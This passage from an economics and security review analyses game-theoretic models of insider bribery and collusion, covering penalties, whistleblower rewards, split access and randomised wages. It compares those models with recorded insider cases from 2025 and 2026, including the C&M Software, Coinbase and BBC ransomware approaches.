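| A–B | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| B–C | 50 | 60 | 110 |
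| Both | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The defender should cut only the cheaper link and put up with the remaining pair.

Guo and colleagues use the $\varepsilon$-core to predict which coalitions form. This is the set of outcomes in which no subset of attackers could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by breaking away (this $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the poachers' bonus). Two coalitions that merge can still carry out both of their original plans, so merging never reduces their total. All the groups that can reach one another therefore join together. They can divide the proceeds in any way, so the defender can't rely on a dispute over shares.

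Choosing which links to cut is hard in large networks. Guo and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every case. Their algorithm finds good approximate answers for networks of realistic size.

The prediction that everyone joins comes from leaving out the drawbacks of a larger conspiracy. In the bribery example, each additional insider wants at least 70 and might reveal the plan. An attacker should recruit a second insider only if that insider adds more than 70 to the gain.

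### Penalties and rewards

Heavier penalties can encourage bribery when the insider's job is to catch the attacker. A smuggler who faces a fine of 500 will pay an inspector up to 500 not to report him, but only up to 50 if the fine is 50. Garoupa and Jellal conclude in *Information Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* that a heavier penalty for the original offence makes collusion more likely, and so forces the government to spend more on detecting bribery. The best penalty for smuggling may therefore be below the maximum.

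The economist Jean Tirole brought this kind of collusion into the theory of organisations. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argues that coalitions within a hierarchy can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and the information that reaches the top. An owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker, but the worker can pay the supervisor to hide the evidence. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add a bribe that the worker pays in advance for the supervisor to stop looking for evidence. In a computer system, the equivalents would be an administrator bribed to delete a log and one bribed never to check it.

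The obvious way to prevent a bribe is to pay more for evidence than anyone would pay to hide it. *Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who stands to make £10m from a hotel that might damage local wildlife. If the regulator promises the auditor £10.1m for evidence of damage, the developer can't afford a large enough bribe. But the regulator then has to pay £10.1m every time the auditor finds such evidence.

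A reward for reporting an attacker's approach is cheaper because the employer pays only when somebody reports. In the bribery example with 20 per cent detection, an insider who can collect 30 by reporting the attacker won't help for less than 100, which leaves no bribe that both sides would accept. The main risk is that an insider and a friend stage a fake approach and share the reward.

False accusations also limit how large a reward can be. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, note that if the employer catches only some false reports, a large enough reward leads monitors to report everyone. Suppose a monitor earns 50, and the employer detects a false accusation 20 per cent of the time and then withholds both the pay and the reward. Accusing an innocent person pays if

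$$0.8\,(50 + R) > 50$$

which is true for any reward $R$ above 12.5. A monitor who can threaten a false report can also extort money from innocent people.

Insiders may also keep quiet for fear of revenge. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show that if the employer acts on every report and only on reports, the culprit can tell who talked and can threaten retaliation in advance. The employer therefore has to make its actions a less reliable sign that somebody talked. Suppose 5 per cent of departments contain somebody who reports a problem, and the company audits all of these and a random 20 per cent of the others. It then audits 24 per cent of departments, and the chance that somebody talked in an audited department is only about one in five. This protection requires many audits of departments that nobody complained about.

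### Splitting access

A company can also make each insider less useful to the attacker. If an action requires two insiders, and each wants 70, the attacker has to pay 140 for something worth 100. If catching one of them exposes the other, each faces a 36 per cent chance of detection instead of 20, and their combined price rises to 236.

Splitting access isn't possible when every member of a team has to know the whole secret. Laszka, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Managing the Weakest Link*, consider a manager who must share a secret worth $S$ with $k$ employees, and a spy who can bribe one person but doesn't know who is on the team. Nobody knows exactly how much it would take to bribe a given employee. In the simplest case, the necessary amount for employee $i$ is equally likely to be anywhere between some minimum and a maximum $h_i$, which is less than $S$. Each extra pound then adds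 the same amount to the chance of success, so the spy does best to offer either $h_i$ or nothing. If the employee knows the secret with probability $a_i$, a bribe of $h_i$ is worthwhile only when

$$a_i S > h_i$$

The manager is therefore safe if $a_i$ is below $h_i/S$ for everyone. These probabilities have to add up to the team size, so a perfectly safe choice exists whenever

$$k < \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_N}{S}$$

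where $N$ is the number of qualified employees.

For example, take a secret worth 100 and ten employees. Five are trustworthy, with a maximum of 60, and the other five have a maximum of 20. The right-hand side is 4.

| Team | Chance that a trustworthy employee knows | Chance that another employee knows | Spy's expected profit | Manager's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same three trustworthy employees every time | 100% for those three | 0% | 40 | 100 |
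| Three, partly at random | 45% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Five, partly at random | 70% | 30% | 10 | 50 |

Always choosing the most trustworthy people is the worst of these policies, because the spy then knows whom to bribe. In the last row, the spy is equally likely to approach any of the ten employees and finds somebody who knows the secret half the time. Laszka and colleagues prove that when no perfectly safe choice exists, the manager should give every employee, even the least trustworthy, some chance of being on the team.

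The model assumes that the spy loses the bribe if the employee doesn't know the secret. A spy who pays only on delivery would do much better. In the middle row, offering 60 to a trustworthy employee would then give an expected profit of $0.45 \times (100 - 60) = 18$, so the manager would no longer be safe. Random selection still lowers the spy's chance of success, but the spy also has to lose something when an approach fails. A reward for reporting approaches could help here, since an employee who doesn't know the secret has nothing to sell and so has a reason to report the spy.

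### Making the price hard to guess

In the bribery example, the attacker knows the insider's lowest price. If the attacker has to guess it, some deals will fail even though both sides could gain. Suppose the company watches half its insiders closely, with a 25 per cent chance of detection, and the other half loosely, with a 10 per cent chance. Each insider knows which group they are in, but the attacker doesn't. The lowest prices are 85 and 40. If the attacker makes a single offer, the choice is between

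$$0.5 \times (100 - 40) = 30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 - 85 = 15$$

so the attacker offers 40, and half the insiders refuse. If the company watched everyone equally, with a 17.5 per cent chance of detection, the lowest price would be 62.5 and every approach would succeed. The amount of scrutiny is the same on average, but uneven scrutiny halves the number of deals. The insiders can't easily undo this by telling the attacker their price, because those who would accept 40 have every reason to claim that they need 85.

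Ortner and Chassang develop this idea for an employer, a monitor and a criminal. The employer detects a suppressed report with probability $q$ and can punish the monitor only by taking away their wage $w$, so the monitor accepts any bribe above $qw$. The criminal's profit from the crime is $\pi$, and the cost of prosecution, $k$, is larger. If every monitor earns the same wage, the employer must pay $\pi/q$ to deter the crime. With a profit of 10, a prosecution cost of 20 and a 20 per cent chance of detection, that wage is 50. A bribe would then have to exceed 10, the criminal's whole profit.

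The employer can get the same result for half the money by paying 50 to half the monitors and nothing to the rest (wages here are measured above what the monitor could earn elsewhere). A criminal who offers slightly more than zero has a one in two chance of prosecution, which costs 10 on average. Offering slightly more than 10 works every time but leaves no profit, so neither offer makes the crime worthwhile.

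The cheapest arrangement spreads wages between 0 and $\pi/q$ so that the share of monitors who earn at most $w$ is

$$\frac{k - \pi}{k - qw}$$

In the example, half the monitors get nothing extra, two thirds get 25 or less, and the average is 15.3. Heavier penalties also become useful when wages vary. If prosecution costs the criminal 40 instead of 20, the equal wage still has to be 50, because the criminal will pay the known price of 10. With the best spread of wages, the average falls to 6.8, because a criminal who offers too little risks a larger penalty.

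Varied wages are less certain to save money when monitors have scruples. Suppose a monitor accepts a bribe only if it exceeds $qw$ plus an extra amount that reflects the monitor's scruples, which the employer and the criminal can't see. Ortner and Chassang prove that varied wages help if larger extra amounts are less common than smaller ones throughout the range, and hurt if they are more common throughout.

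For example, suppose personal costs range from 0 to 20 and the share of monitors with a cost below $x$ is $(x/20)^2$, so strong scruples are more common than weak ones. If $qw$ is 2 for everyone, a bribe of 12 succeeds with 25 per cent of monitors. If the employer spends the same amount but $qw$ is 0 for half of them and 4 for the other half, the bribe succeeds with 36 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second, which is 26 per cent overall, slightly more than before.

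An employer probably doesn't know how scruples vary among its staff, but it may be able to learn enough from their reports. The total number of reports is a poor guide, because a rise could mean either more crime or less bribery. Ortner and Chassang show that the employer should instead compare reports from monitors on different wages under the current policy. Suppose monitors on low, middle and high wages report crimes in 2, 3 and 6 per cent of cases. If criminals didn't change their behaviour, moving a few monitors from the middle wage to the other two in equal numbers would raise reports, since the average of 2 and 6 is more than 3. Once criminals adjust, the move will reduce crime. If the middle group reported crimes in 5 per cent of cases instead, the employer should make wages more equal. The method works only for small changes, and only if the new policy doesn't make monitors more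 willing to take bribes.

Stapenhurst and Clausen's scheme gives both sides private information. In the simplest version, the regulator secretly gives the auditor and the developer each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor produces evidence, the regulator pays £10.1m to whichever of them has a number at least twice the other's. Half the time neither does and the regulator pays nothing, so the expected cost is £5.05m instead of £10.1m.

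If the developer offers to split the £10m profit equally, a player with a number close to 1 refuses, because they will win about half the time, which is worth slightly more than £5m. The players who might still accept all have numbers below about 0.99. Those with the highest remaining numbers are now in the same position, so they refuse too. The cut-off falls to 0.98 and keeps falling until nobody accepts. The used-car market can collapse in a similar way, because a seller's willingness to sell suggests that the car is bad.

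This simple version fails if a criminal gang can enforce agreements between the players. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that a version with an extra random number prevents every deal, even with such a gang, and that no scheme that does so can cost appreciably less. They also find that the cost is inversely proportional to the number of monitors.

The scheme is awkward because the developer wins £10.1m a quarter of the time when the auditor finds evidence. The regulator can raise the auditor's chance of winning, but would still sometimes be paying the person who tried to build the harmful hotel. A company seems very unlikely to offer a hacker such a prize. Against an outside attacker, the defender can probably vary only the insider's incentives, as Ortner and Chassang propose.

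### The cost of distrust

All these measures treat the insider as someone who can be bought, which may lower the insider's price. Suppose a loyal insider would need an extra 40 to betray their colleagues. With 20 per cent detection, their lowest price is 110, and no deal is possible. The company then introduces intrusive checks that raise detection to 25 per cent. This adds 15 to the price, but if the checks destroy the insider's loyalty, the price falls to 85 and a deal becomes possible. Joshi and colleagues' warning that such measures can turn an employee hostile therefore matters even when the measures raise detection as intended.

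Unequal wages are likely to be especially resented. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely monitors are watched instead, since closer scrutiny doesn't cost an honest monitor any money. New York police did something similar when they posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could then no longer tell which inspectors were safe to bribe. The employer could also tie pay to something an outsider can't easily see, such as length of service or the number of past reports. Staff may consider this fairer than a lottery, but an attacker who researches a target's career could work out some of this information.

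Splitting access between two people slows down honest work, because tasks that need both have to wait until both are available. Choosing a team partly at random can also leave out the best person for the job. Laszka and colleagues assume that all candidates are equally qualified, so a manager with only one real expert can't follow their advice without harming the project.

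## How well do the models match recorded attacks?

An attacker and an insider can agree on any bribe between the insider's lowest price and the attacker's whole gain. One recent bribe was very close to the bottom of that range. In July 2025 hackers stole about 800 million reais ($140m) from six Brazilian financial institutions through C&M Software, a company that connects banks to the central bank's instant-payment system. CyberInsider reports that investigators allege a C&M employee sold the hackers his login for 5,000 reais and later took another 10,000 for technical help. Together the payments were worth about $2,700, or one real for every 53,000 stolen. The 800 million figure may be too low, since MalwareTips' *Police in Brazil Arrest a Suspect Over $100M Banking Hack* quotes police who put one institution's loss at $100m.

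Other attackers pay insiders by the item. In 2025 the US crypto exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff abroad for customer data, which they used to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over money. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, describes a lawsuit against TaskUs, which employed some of the staff. The lawsuit alleges that the criminals paid $200 per photo of a customer's account, and that one employee sometimes took 200 photos in a day, which would have earned her $40,000. TaskUs says the lawsuit has no merit. At one photo for each of the 69,000 customers affected, the bribes would total $13.8m. Coinbase paid out $311.2m in 2025 in reimbursements and legal costs, according to the annual report reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

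Ransomware gangs offer insiders a share of the ransom. In July 2025 a gang member offered Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter, 15 per cent of any ransom for access to his work computer. Tidy's article *'You'll never need to work again'* recounts that the offer soon rose to 25 per cent, with a deposit of half a bitcoin (about $55,000) as a guaranteed minimum. The gang hoped for a ransom in the tens of millions.

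Offering a share suits an attacker who may never get paid. Suppose the gang demands $20m and there is a 10 per cent chance that the BBC would pay. The offer is then worth about $550,000 to the insider, but the gang owes the share only if the BBC pays. A share also gives the insider a reason to make the attack work, so the insider is less likely to take the money and do nothing. The deposit addresses the risk that the attacker takes the login and doesn't pay.

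Two cases from 2026 involve insiders who worked with the attackers for months or years. Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to a conspiracy. As part of it, the U.S. Department of Justice says, he told the BlackCat gang the negotiating positions of five of his clients. He did this for a cut of the profits, according to Insurance Journal's *Former Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Aiding Attackers* (2026), and the five clients paid $75.3m. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, sold parts of hacking tools to a Russian broker. He must forfeit $1.3m, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. That is probably close to what he earned. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero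 Days* puts his employer's loss at $35m.

| Case | Insider's payment | Sum at stake | Payment as a share | What happened to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&M Software | About $2,700 | About $140m stolen | 0.002% | Arrested |
| Defence contractor | About $1.3m | $35m lost by the employer | 3.7% | 87 months in prison |
| Coinbase | About $13.8m at the alleged price | $311.2m paid out by Coinbase | 4.4% | Fired; police arrested one former agent |
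| Ransomware negotiator | A cut of the profits | $75.3m in ransoms | Not known | Pleaded guilty |
| BBC reporter | 25% (offered) | Tens of millions (hoped for) | 25% | Refused |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because two are fractions of the defender's loss and the others are fractions of the attacker's gain. But they differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so a model with one fixed fee per unit of help, such as *BG-FlipIn*, can't describe them all. The C&M employee may not have known how much the hackers hoped to steal. Most of the models assume that he would have, in which case he would presumably have asked for more.

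### Who approaches whom

In the game of Feng and colleagues, the insider makes the attacker a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In most of the recorded approaches, the attacker approached the insider instead. The C&M employee told police that the hackers had approached him, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, and the BBC's would-be attacker set the terms and then improved them without receiving a counter-offer. When the attacker makes the only offer, theory predicts a bribe close to the lowest the insider would accept. This prediction fits the C&M case better than the BBC case.

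The gang also picked the wrong person, since Tidy didn't have the high-level access to the BBC's systems that it had assumed. The spy in the model of Laszka, Johnson and colleagues loses the bribe after a wrong guess. But this gang would not have paid its deposit until Tidy handed over his login, so it lost only three days of messages and could easily try somebody else.

Feng and colleagues also predict that attackers will approach employees with little power. Support agents and a junior developer fit that prediction, but a general manager doesn't. The C&M case also supports the objection that their model uses one number for both an insider's influence and his stake. The developer's login gave access to 800 million reais, yet he presumably had very little to lose if his employer suffered.

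The lawsuit alleges that insiders at TaskUs recruited other insiders. In Hu and colleagues' model, an insider would have no reason to do this, because each new seller lowers the price for the rest. But if the buyer pays $200 a photo regardless of how many people sell, the recruiter still gets the same price and may earn a commission. Recruiting does increase the recruiter's risk of exposure. TaskUs fired 226 people in January 2025, and the lawsuit claims this was because it couldn't identify everyone involved. TaskUs says it found only two employees who stole data.

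### Did the insiders weigh the risk?

There are some signs that they did. 10alert reports that the C&M employee kept changing phones to avoid detection. Williams's lawyer said that his client, who had access to all of the company's products, sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm", according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. A defence lawyer has an obvious reason to say this, but if it's true, Williams's scruples depended on what he was selling. The model of Chen and colleagues can't represent such scruples, because its insiders sell everything or nothing.

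The bribe itself contains some information about the risk. An insider who weighs it accepts a bribe $b$ only if it covers the effort $e$ and the expected penalty $qF$, and so must believe that

$$q < \frac{b-e}{F}$$

Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* that Williams had to pay $10m in restitution on top of the $1.3m. If he had foreseen that bill and ignored prison, selling would have been worthwhile only if he put the chance of getting caught below about 12 per cent. If he also valued each year of freedom at $1m, the limit falls to 7 per cent. He sold eight components over three years, so a 7 per cent limit for all the sales works out at less than 1 per cent per component.

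If a conviction would have been as bad for the C&M employee as losing 300,000 reais, he should have refused unless he thought the risk of conviction was below 5 per cent. Police arrested him within about a day of the attack becoming public.

These limits don't show that either man calculated anything. An insider who never thinks about prison accepts the same bribes as one who thinks about it carefully and expects to get away with it, but stricter monitoring deters only the second. To tell them apart, an employer would need to see how acceptances change with the risk of detection, and a single case can't show that.

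### Is one insider enough?

At C&M, one login was apparently enough. Requiring two people to approve large transfers would have added little to the cost of bribes compared with the haul. Even bribing ten employees at 15,000 reais each would have cost 150,000 reais, or 0.02 per cent of the haul. Splitting access protects the system because any employee the hackers approach might report them. If each has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten stay silent is less than 3 per cent. The models of splitting access concentrate on the price of bribes, but with this much money at stake the reporting rate is far more important.

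Employers don't always make reporting easy. Tidy consulted a senior editor before playing along, and after three days he planned to ask the BBC's security team for advice. Before he could, the gang flooded his phone with login requests, hoping he would accept one by mistake. The BBC then cut him off from all its systems as a precaution. An ordinary employee who reported an approach and was treated the same way would lose email for a few days and get no reward. The flood of requests also shows that an attacker whose bribe fails may still attack from outside.

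An insider can also be an attacker. Besides leaking his clients' positions, Martino conspired with two other people to carry out ransomware attacks on companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A model that treats attacker and insider as one coalition fits him better than one with three separate players. In October 2026, FBI agents arrested an executive at a Canadian security firm in an investigation of the ShinyHunters hacking group. A source quoted in *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (Krebs, 2026) said the firm specialised in ransomware negotiations. The accusation was unproven when Krebs reported it.

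### What the insider's information was worth

Most of the insider games assume that inside information makes attacks cheaper or quicker. Martino's information instead raised the amount that a successful attack could earn. CyberScoop says he passed on details of his clients' negotiating limits and insurance cover.

Suppose a gang makes one final demand, and knows only that the victim's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 million. The victim pays a demand of $D$ million with probability $1 - D/20$, so the gang expects

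$$D\left(1 - \frac{D}{20}\right)$$

which is highest at $D = 10$ and gives 5 million. A gang that knows the limit demands exactly that and collects 10 million on average. The tip-off doubles the gang's revenue, although real negotiations involve several offers and so reveal some of the limit anyway. In FlipIt, doubling the prize would have the same effect on the contest as halving the attacker's move cost.

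A case in Brazil is closer to the archive game, in which a tip-off tells the thief where the guard will stand. In July 2026 a court convicted an official at a prosecutors' office and two other people over leaks to the PCC, a large criminal gang. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Justiça condena servidor do Ministério Público e mais dois* (2026), the official had supplied his login, which let suspects anticipate arrests and searches.

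### The deals nobody records

Recorded cases are a biased sample, because undetected deals never reach court and few employees say publicly that they turned down a bribe. Tidy's account exists because the gang happened to choose a journalist. According to a person quoted by Fortune (2025), the hackers who bribed Coinbase's support staff also targeted other outsourcing firms and succeeded only some of the time. Those attempts are much less well known.

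Large losses are harder to hide, so the sample probably exaggerates the average loss. Suppose 100 small deals each cost the defender 1 million and 10 large deals each cost 100 million. If investigators uncover 10 per cent of the small deals and 80 per cent of the large ones, the records contain 18 cases with an average loss of 45 million, compared with a true average of 10 million.

The sample also makes insiders look cheaper to bribe than they are. In the earlier example, where half the insiders would accept 40 and half would want 85, the attacker offered 40. A researcher who saw only completed deals would conclude that every insider costs 40. Nor can researchers calculate the chance of detection from convictions alone, because everyone convicted was caught.

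An employer with two independent ways of finding corrupt insiders can estimate a little better what share of them it finds. Suppose monitoring finds 12, colleagues' reports find 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 4 of the 10 whom colleagues reported, so it probably finds about 40 per cent of all corrupt insiders. The 12 it found therefore imply a total of about 30. Together the two methods found 18, or 60 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is too high if some insiders are good at avoiding both methods.

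Even the date of detection can be uncertain. According to HCAMag's *'We said no'*, Coinbase said its monitoring had detected the staff's improper access in the months before the extortion email, which the company's filing dates to 11 May 2025 (Coinbase, 2025). Coinbase dated the breach to late December 2024, but the lawsuit says the thefts began in September 2024. Any estimate of the detection rate depends heavily on whether the insiders went unnoticed for weeks or months.

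### Which parameters can a defender estimate?

The defender's move cost is the easiest to estimate. A company can add up the staff time and lost work each time it resets passwords or reinstalls a server. The attacker's move cost is much harder, though a bribe puts a price on part of it.

Suppose the C&M hackers' only cost was the $2,700 bribe and a night of control was worth $140m. In the timetable version of FlipIt, the defender would have to reset access about 26,000 times a night to make the attack unprofitable. If the hackers also spent $1m on software, accomplices and laundering, about 70 resets a night would be enough, which is still impractical. Limiting how much one login could move would work much better. With the extra $1m of costs, a cap of $1m a night would make the attack lose money.

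The timetable game also offers a way to estimate the cost ratio without knowing either cost. With $d$ defensive moves and $a$ attacks a day, the equilibrium formulas give

$$\frac{C_A}{C_D} = \frac{d}{a}$$

whichever side is faster. A company that resets access 12 times a year and finds 4 attacks would conclude that attacks cost three times as much as resets, and that its payoff is two thirds of the value of full control. But if it missed two attacks out of every three, there were really 12 attacks, the costs are equal and the payoff is zero. The estimate also assumes that both sides are playing the equilibrium, so it can't be used to test whether they are. For that, the company would need to measure the costs separately and compare the predicted ratio with the observed one.

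No one seems to have reliably measured how the two move costs changed in 2025 and 2026. The annual studies of cybercrime and insider risk cited earlier report losses and spending, which depend on how often each side moves as well as on the cost of a move. A rise in the number of attacks wouldn't show how the two costs changed either. If both move costs halve, both sides in the timetable game move twice as often, but their shares of control and their payoffs stay the same.

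### What researchers have tested

The models differ greatly in how much contact they have had with real attackers, real data or even real people.

| Model | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Airport patrols | In use, with payoffs from experts, but no long trial against the old schedules |
| Poaching patrols | Field patrols, compared with a weak baseline |
| Weakest-link contests | Students in a laboratory |
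| Attackers who split their gains equally | Online players |
| FlipIt without an insider | People playing against a computer, and simulations |
| Data theft through an employee's account | Real upload records, but a calculated thief |
| Control games with a corrupt insider | Simulations with chosen numbers |

The last row covers *BG-FlipIn* and the games of Hu et al., Chen et al., Liu and Wang, Feng et al., and Xu et al. Their examples use assumed costs, stakes and fees, and none of these values was fitted to a recorded bribe.

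Simulations of this kind can show what a formula implies but not whether it is right. The runs in *BG-FlipIn*, for example, reproduced the theorem's reversed sign. A simulation that drew random gaps and delays and counted the hours would have exposed the mistake in Feng and colleagues' formula for the attacker's share of control.
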